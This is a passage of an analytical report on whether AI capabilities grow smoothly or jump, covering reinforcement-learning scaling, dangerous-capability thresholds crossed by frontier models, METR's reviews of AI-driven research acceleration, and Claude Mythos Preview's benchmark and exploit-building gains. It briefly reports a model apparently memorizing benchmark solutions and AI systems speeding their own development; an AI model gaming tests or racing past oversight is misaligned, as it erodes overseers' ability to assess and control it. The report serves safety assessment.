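where *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* the ceiling that the model approaches, *C*_mid the compute at which it has made half the total gain, and *B* the steepness of the rise. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The forecast also worked for a larger model, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

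Their preferred method had a steepness of about 2, which gives the following shape:

| Compute relative to the midpoint | Share of the total gain |
|---:|---:|
| 1/4 | 6% |
| 1/2 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |

This curve is smooth, but a tester would need to plot performance against reinforcement learning compute to see that. If the midpoint came at 1% of pre-training compute, performance would go from 6% to 94% of the gain while total training compute grew by less than 4%. Plotted against total training compute, the rise would look almost vertical.

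Each forecast also applies to only one training method. Khatri and colleagues found that different methods have different ceilings. For example, calculating a model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one set-up. Some methods that looked better at first ended up worse. To make their fits more stable, the researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so the curves are least informative about how an ability begins. They tested the forecasts on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, but an assessor wants to know about kinds of tasks the developer didn't train for.

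Cheng, Huang and colleagues checked this last point in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Curves fitted to the first 200 training steps predicted mathematics scores and overall averages well up to step 350, at almost twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Khatri's curve, which has a ceiling, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has none, fitted the early data about equally well. One of the two training runs later followed the line more closely, and the other levelled off.

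Once a developer has settled on a method, it can forecast performance about one doubling of reinforcement-learning compute ahead, at least on the kind of task it trains for. This supports continuity within a method, but it doesn't help when a developer first adopts one, which is when o1 and R1 departed from the earlier trend. Shah and colleagues considered it unlikely but possible that a technique with its own scaling law would appear. Reinforcement learning for reasoning comes close to that, although the resulting gain in general capability was worth about two years of progress, not ten.

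### New skills or more reliable ones

If reinforcement learning only makes existing skills more reliable, an assessor could find those skills in the base model by letting it try many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the training mostly does only this. They gave base models and their trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

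The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. As training continued, accuracy on one attempt rose, but the range of problems the models could solve shrank.

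Luck could explain some of the base models' successes, because a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. The researchers therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base models were already fairly likely to write the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did enable it to solve problems it could not solve before.

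#### Replies to the reliability view

Yue and colleagues studied fairly short training runs and suggest that longer training or better exploration might produce new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies that went beyond the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of problems.

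Cheng and colleagues found that both sides can be right. Their most common result matched Yue's: training raised success on one attempt but lowered it within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Adding coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

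They also compared the strategies in the answers. The trained model used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, compared with 3.2 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts just by using rare strategies more often.

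#### What this means for an assessor

If the reliability view held for dangerous tasks, testers could find a skill in the base model before the developer made it reliable. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so testers could use its results over many attempts to forecast what training might bring out. This forecast can be too low, however. On BoxNet, the base model still failed after 1,024 attempts on many problems that the trained model could solve.

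Making an existing skill more reliable can also create a new danger in practice. Pass@*k* reflects what a user can achieve only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. An attacker can run 256 programs and see which one works, but a novice with 256 procedures for making a pathogen, 255 of them wrong, may have no safe or affordable way to find the right one. For that person, a change from 1% to 60% reliability matters more than whether the base model already had the skill.

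### From no success to mastery

The hardest case for a tester is a task on which the base model never seems to succeed. Sun and colleagues (2025) studied programming tasks that went from no success to mastery during reinforcement learning. The training method itself suggests why the change could be abrupt. The model learns from a question only if its 16 answers include both successes and failures. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, where *p* is the pass rate:

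| Pass rate | Chance of at least one success in 16 answers |
|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, the model would usually need to see a question about 60 times before learning anything from it. Each success then makes further successes more likely, so learning speeds up. A tester watching the score would see a long flat period and then a rapid rise, much as in the simple networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed.

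DeepSeek's R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times, so it could not have learned to answer very hard ones by waiting for a lucky answer to each. It would have had to improve on easier questions first and carry over what it learned. A developer can help by starting with easier versions of a task or giving credit for partial success. An assessor who sees only failures from a base model should therefore ask what related tasks the developer plans to train it on.

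How well reinforcement learning can train a model for a dangerous task depends largely on how easily a program can check the result. Many cyberattacks are easy to check automatically, because the attacking program either gains access or doesn't. Laboratory work with pathogens is much harder to check, so reinforcement learning is more likely to improve a model's skill at it indirectly, through better general reasoning. A developer that sees a large gain in mathematics and programming after changing its training therefore has more reason to expect a similar gain in cyberattacks than in practical biology.

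## Dangerous-capability thresholds crossed from 2024 to 2026

In the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated its first reasoning model, o1-preview, "medium" under its own policy for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It had rated GPT-4o "low". Over the next 26 months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported at least seven more cases in which a model reached a threshold or the developer could no longer rule this out.

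Most of these findings come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. The table shows the number of days between the publication of each finding and the next.

| Date | Developer and model | Domain and threshold | Earlier finding | Days between | What changed | Type of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | CBRN weapons, "medium" | GPT-4o: "low" | 35 | Could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Demonstrated |
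| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons, help for people with basic training | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: below | 87 | More help to people in a bioweapons planning trial | Precaution |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical, "High" | o3: below | 92 | "High" no longer ruled out, without definitive evidence | Precaution |
| 1 Aug 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons, early-warning level | Gemini 2.5 Pro: below | about 45 | More technical knowledge in some scenarios | Early warning |
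| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber, "High" | GPT-5.2-Codex: below | 49 | "High" no longer ruled out | Precaution |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 | Claude Opus 4: similar level not ruled out | 320 | Crossing now judged likely | Probable crossing |
| 1 Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cyber, "Critical" | GPT-5.3-Codex: treated as "High" | 208 | "Critical" first not ruled out, then declared | Declared crossing |
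| 10 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI research, pace of progress doubled | August Risk Report: less than doubled | 88 | Expectations about future models | Expected crossing |

(For Mythos Preview and Astra, the count starts from an older finding, not from the model released just before.)

The number of days between published ratings is a poor measure of how fast an ability grew, because developers choose when to publish. OpenAI released o1-preview 35 days after publishing GPT-4o's rating, but 122 days after releasing GPT-4o.

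### Which crossings came with a warning

GPT-4o's "low" rating alone gave little reason to expect a "medium" rating five weeks later. In between, OpenAI had changed its training method, and reinforcement learning for reasoning brought large gains for little extra compute. The "medium" rating concerned help for experts, who already know much of what they need. OpenAI's policy at the time still allowed it to release a model with that rating.

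In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name at the time for a package of security and misuse protections.) It applied them to Claude Opus 4 three months later. In a small trial, people using Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Even the higher average was well below the maximum score. Both models could write out extended reasoning, so Anthropic had not just switched to a new kind of training, although Opus belonged to a larger and more expensive line.

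OpenAI's warning before ChatGPT agent was less precise. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI made the precautionary finding 142 days later, for a model that could browse the web and use a terminal to carry out long tasks. Such a model may help a user more than one that only answers questions, so the tools may have mattered as much as any growth in knowledge.

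In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" capability in cyberattacks. It first treated a model as "High" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Less than seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical".

In at least three of the eight findings, therefore, the developer had already warned publicly about that level. The warnings were useful because safeguards take time to build, but none gave a score or a date, so they are hard to count as successful forecasts. A developer that expects to cross a threshold "soon" will be right whether the ability grows smoothly or jumps.

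### Why a crossing is not a jump

As the earlier examples of safety margins showed, a model can cross a threshold through ordinary growth in capability, and its capabilities can also jump without crossing one. To identify a jump, a reader needs scores for several earlier models on the same test, which a ruling of "below" or "High" doesn't include.

Models can improve on tests of dangerous capabilities without crossing a threshold, as happened with CB-2, Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes CB-2 as the ability to replace the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, also fell short. In passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic reported that it gave Mythos 5.2 to expert teams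 and had graders assess their work. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier.

That is a large increase on one measure. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so those scores still had plenty of room to rise. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2, but asks what higher number would have counted as a crossing, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. His question is fair, because nobody can calculate the remaining margin unless the developer sets that number beforehand.

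### How precautionary findings blur the date

A developer makes a precautionary finding when it hasn't shown that a model is above a threshold but can't rule it out. This is sensible for safety, because a possibly dangerous model gets protections while testers are still arguing about it. It also means that the finding may come months before or after the threshold is crossed.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and testers can measure a model's real level only to within 5 points. They can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold once it reaches 55, and they can't show that it has until it reaches 65. If ability grows by 13.6 points a year, as in the earlier example of a general index, almost nine months pass between the two.

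Anthropic's findings on known biological weapons were spread over even longer. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic considered its similar CB-1 threshold "likely crossed" in April 2026. On 1 September it wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". The whole process took 15 months, and the threshold itself changed along the way, because the older one also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. (In between, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but Opus 5 was not its most capable model.)

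The period of uncertainty was shorter for Astra and did not involve growth between models. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold, and declared the threshold crossed 25 days later. Treating each date as a measurement would suggest that Astra's ability changed between them, but OpenAI may only have completed its assessment.

Precautionary findings provide some evidence about jumps. In the example with an uncertainty of 5 points, a model that gained 12 points in one interval could go from 54, where testers can rule out a crossing, to 66, where they can demonstrate one. A smaller gain would be much more likely to leave it in the uncertain range between those scores. Three of the eight findings are explicitly precautionary, which is weak evidence that those models did not leap far past their thresholds. The evidence is weak because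 poor tests widen the uncertain range. If testers can place a model only to within 15 points, a gain of almost 30 could still end in a precautionary finding.

o1-preview went from one rating to a demonstrated higher one without a precautionary stage, and it was the model with the clearest change in training method. This is what one would expect from a jump. But a single case can't establish the pattern, and OpenAI may have had less reason to use a precautionary category for a level at which it could still release the model.

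### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's latest crossing concerns its policy's threshold for automated AI research, not what any one model can do. The policy includes this threshold because AI systems that speed up their own development could leave people less time to test and protect each new model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter on the company's filings, describes the policy's two ways to reach the threshold: a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress, largely because of AI.

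The policy defines progress as having doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can count a doubling it observes or one it expects.

The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose models gained 10 points a year at first, then 14 because the company hired more people, and finally 20 with help from AI. The final rate is double the first but only 43% higher than the second. Under its policy, Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The second comparison should stop a burst of hiring from counting as automation, as long as the company can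 tell how much of the growth came from AI.

#### The reports of February and August

The first Risk Report under the new policy, in February 2026, focused on whether AI could fully automate research. METR reviewed it and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said the report's evidence did not establish this. METR criticised the small staff survey Anthropic relied on and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic's argument left out.

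In April, Anthropic addressed the acceleration of AI progress in the Mythos Preview system card. *Section 2* summarises its reasons for thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The company attributed the gains to advances by human researchers and found that early claims of large contributions from AI did not hold up. Staff were about four times as productive with the model, but that does not make progress four times as fast. Anthropic also acknowledged that its measurement was backward-looking, covering the models that came before Mythos Preview.

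Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. It disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low. But the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best tests based on individual tasks had saturated, so they could no longer be used to measure how far a model was from the threshold. The pace of progress therefore became the more important evidence.

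In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a factor just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

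#### METR's two reviews

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 11 days of progress at the old pace, which is far too little to measure.

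Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. METR nevertheless concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The dispute was partly about presentation. "Less than two" and "about two" can describe the same estimate but give readers quite different ideas of how much margin is left.

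The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a later period. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes two, so whether the rate of progress had doubled can't be determined from the scores alone.

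METR's overall estimate of the speed-up was also about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A simple proportional split of the extra 0.9 would attribute 0.72 to AI, which most people would call substantial.

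Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months before. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and METR warned in its review of the February report that people answer such questions unreliably. Even if the numbers are accurate, they are consistent with only a doubling of progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run, and some of the extra work may not lead to better models.

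The size of the speed-up also depends on which models are counted. METR had scores for three internal models, whose training finished between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate. The evidence looks more like a lasting increase in the rate when the internal models are included. Only a lasting increase would make the old assessment interval too long from then on.

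Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' findings and the policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

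#### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did this work. It filed a prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*). It amended it again on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Zinner compares the three versions of the passage on the research threshold.

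In October, Anthropic warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* alongside the models' system card. In the card, Anthropic said it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

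A day later, in the second amendment, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The two documents' apparently contradictory statements can both be true, because the system card concerns one model, the prospectus concerns the company's expected rate of progress, and the policy allows either to trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic should have found the threshold crossed in the system card too, given that METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 only days earlier.

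A prospectus is an unusual place to announce a safety finding. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every serious risk, so Anthropic may have been more willing to declare that a threshold had been crossed there than in a document about a new product. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications.

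#### Recognising acceleration too late

Anthropic's admission of 2 November matters for assessment intervals because a developer that sets its interval using an old growth rate needs to notice quickly when the rate changes. Benchmark scores reveal such a change slowly. Suppose scores normally rise by 13.6 points a year, and individual models typically land within 2 points of the trend. If the rate doubles, scores pull away from the old trend by about 1.1 points a month, so they take three and a half months to get 4 points above it, enough to stand out from the usual scatter. If another three months pass between the research and a finished, tested model, the company will recognise the change more than six months after it began.

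METR dates the change in Anthropic's scores to October 2025. Six months later, in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic still attributed its gains to human researchers. In August it remained fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, though it now thought AI was a key factor in the faster progress that followed. Anthropic may have been partly right, because hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration and AI could have sustained it.

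The main advantage of counting expected progress, rather than waiting for a demonstrated doubling, is that a developer can act before the scores arrive. But a forecast is harder to check than a test. Anthropic kept METR from communicating material that included forecasts for future models, and it did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Late detection matters because Anthropic has tied several safety measures to the threshold. Zinner lists recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to search the records for misconduct by people or AI systems. The company also plans stronger security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. If it discovers an acceleration six months late, it has six months less to put these measures in place, even if the acceleration was gradual.

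The remaining tests may not help much with timing. On 20 November, METR researchers published further results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure" about these capabilities.

### How much eight findings can show

Eight findings are too few to estimate how often jumps occur. Even if we knew that none of them involved a jump and that they were independent, the calculation used earlier for failed attempts would rule out only jump rates above about 31% of crossings. But they are not independent, because they come from three companies that use similar training methods and study one another's results.

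The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's "medium" for o1-preview meant help for experts, while its "High" for ChatGPT agent meant help for novices, and OpenAI dropped the "medium" level from its policy in April 2025. Google DeepMind sets its early-warning level below the level it considers dangerous. A company with a low threshold will report crossings sooner than one with a high threshold, even if their models are identical.

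A list of crossed thresholds leaves out large jumps in capability that don't reach any threshold, and dangerous new skills for which nobody wrote one. A model may also cross a threshold inside the company long before the public hears of it, as the unreleased models at Anthropic could have done.

In the five cases where a developer's findings on successive models can be compared, the findings were 35 to 92 days apart, less than the six months that Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed between assessments. The developers found these changes because they tested new models when they released them. If they had tested only every six months, they could have learned of a crossing months after the model was in use, even if the ability had grown exactly as forecast.

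## Claude Mythos Preview as a test of the jump hypothesis

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of whether capabilities jump because its testers had an earlier trend to compare it with. Anthropic scored it against previous Anthropic models on the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two months later, Epoch AI published a similar index for cyberattacks.

### The slope ratio

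Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the company looked for a change in pace. It combined the results of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, using item response theory. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic then took three steps:

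1. It kept only the Anthropic models that set a new record, each at its best setting.
2. It chose one of them as a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. It divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the pace had not changed. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, and these two gave the lowest and highest ratios:

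| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope barely changes because it is based on several models released over about two years. Mythos Preview is the only model after the second breakpoint, so its score largely determines the later slope, which more than doubles.

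A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose scores have been rising by 13.6 points a year and one model lands 5.8 points above the trend. We can draw the later line from any point on the old trend to that model:

| Start of the later line | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 months before the model | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 months before | 31.0 | 2.3 |
| 12 months before | 19.4 | 1.4 |

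The model is equally far above the trend in every row. The ratio changes only because we spread the same gain over more months. Even a high ratio could come from either a single step or a lasting increase in pace, and we could tell which only from later models.

Anthropic checked its result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had seemed like a break at the time. Anthropic remained most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so they could not determine its score precisely.

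### Distance from the earlier trend

The distance from the old line is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on a breakpoint. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a single line, rising 13.6 points a year, to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, which is within the normal error.

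At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend, and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead. The trend implied a gain of 2.3 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, the actual gain was about 8 points, or about three and a half times the expected gain.

The 5.8-point lead is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the successor released in June, gives Mythos Preview a 95% interval from 2.7 points below its estimated score to 3.9 above it. This puts the lead between about 3 and 10 points, without allowing for error in the line.

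The lead also depends on which date is used for the model. *How good is Mythos?* points out that it dates other models from general release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview a general release on 9 June, when it released a version of Mythos 5 to the public, the lead would have been about 3.5 points, or three months. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so the company had at least some of the new ability by then.

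### Other benchmarks and other developers

Mythos Preview looks much less unusual on a public index that includes other developers' models. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that it was 5 to 7 months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, but only about one month ahead on Epoch AI's index, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Adding some benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out, and replacing one that it uses, raises the estimate to two months.

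Both results could be right. Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, while the public trend follows the best model from any company. If Anthropic's earlier models were several months behind the leaders, Mythos Preview could have been a large advance for Anthropic and a modest one for the industry. Anthropic's trend matters more for its assessment schedule, because its staff were about to work with a model far more capable than the last one they had tested.

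Some of the scores may also overstate the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, OpenAI found faults in at least 16.4% of the problems, many of which reject correct solutions. That leaves at most 83.6% that a model can fairly be expected to solve. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model had memorized some of the solutions. Anthropic says memorization is not the main explanation for the improvement.

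Revised scores can shrink or enlarge the jump between models. Anthropic originally reported that Opus 4.6 scored 67% on CyberGym and Mythos Preview 83%. It later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which cut the gain from 16 points to 9. In another test, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic reran it on a fixed type of processor, Mythos Preview's result rose by 43% and Opus 4.6's by 2%, so the gap widened.

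### Epoch AI's cyber index

For its cyber index, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. It used a modified version of its general method and compared the scores with a straight-line trend since early 2025. It also adjusted for tests where a perfect score is impossible. For example, ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code of their choice, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks.

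The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the two models could have been equally far ahead, but the central estimates make this seem unlikely.

Since the early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5, further training seems to have added roughly as much cyber ability as four months of ordinary progress. Epoch AI doesn't date the early checkpoint. If it was the version that Anthropic's staff started using on 24 February, the improvement took six weeks. An assessment of the early checkpoint would have been out of date by the time partners received the model.

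*How good is Mythos?* put the model only about three weeks ahead of the trend in cyberattacks, and GPT-5.5 about six weeks ahead. The paper appeared in May, before several of the harder tests, and relied partly on results from the early checkpoint. It also used the median lead across benchmarks, which a few very large gains barely affect. Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on such gains, on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's network simulations and a set of 405 smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency). That estimate is more convincing for the version that partners used, but it largely measures skill at exploiting weaknesses.

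#### Exploiting weaknesses

An attacker usually needs to be able to find a weakness in software and build an exploit for it. There is much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview advanced at building exploits than at finding weaknesses.

Opus 4.6 had built working exploits for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this task into a test with 250 attempts, each starting from one of 50 types of crash that Opus 4.6 had found. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could reliably pick out the most exploitable vulnerabilities. It used four of them to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably.

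The test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic had removed the protective sandbox and other defences. Almost all of the successful attempts used the same two vulnerabilities, so the success rate is a poor guide to how many different weaknesses the model could exploit. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed those two vulnerabilities.

#### Finding weaknesses

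Companies found many more vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If spending on the search rose to more than 3.6 times its 2025 average, companies found fewer vulnerabilities per dollar in May than they had in 2025.

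Older and smaller models could also find weaknesses. The security company AISLE says some small open models recognised several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than earlier tools. Both tests are limited because recognising a vulnerability when shown the right code is easier than finding it in a large program, and earlier tools had already removed many of curl's weaknesses.

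Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advance in finding vulnerabilities is unclear, although the model raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging how serious vulnerabilities were. An improvement in exploitation alone could still greatly increase the danger. If attackers already knew of plenty of vulnerabilities but lacked working exploits, a model that supplied the exploits would remove the main obstacle.

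### What later models did to the trend

Later models initially made Mythos Preview look like a single step up. Anthropic said on 28 May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8's AECI score was on the old trend line. Mythos 5, released on 9 June, scored 161.3. This was 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview's best version, almost exactly the gain expected from two months of growth at the old rate. Anthropic therefore described the trend as "simply shifted up" by Mythos Preview. It argued that Mythos 5 should have moved further from the old line if AI systems had been speeding up their own development.

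Two months was too short to establish this. If progress had been twice as fast, Mythos 5 would have gained about 4.7 points instead of 2.4. The difference is well within the uncertainty in its score, about 4 points either way. METR also called Mythos 5 roughly on trend, but its tests were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released on 24 July, reports a score of 162.1 points, about the same as Mythos 5's. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line. Anthropic saw no further change of pace but did not consider the evidence conclusive. The main evidence of a lasting acceleration came later, from METR's October assessment, which also counted unreleased models.

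The Opus models later also improved sharply on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 vulnerabilities in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In 410 attempts each, Opus 4.8 completed 2 exploits and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, completed 99. Partial progress also increased greatly, but less abruptly, from an average of 5.6 of 16 intermediate goals per attempt to 10.1. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so a general improvement can apparently bring a very large gain in a dangerous skill.

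### Competing explanations

#### A larger model tier

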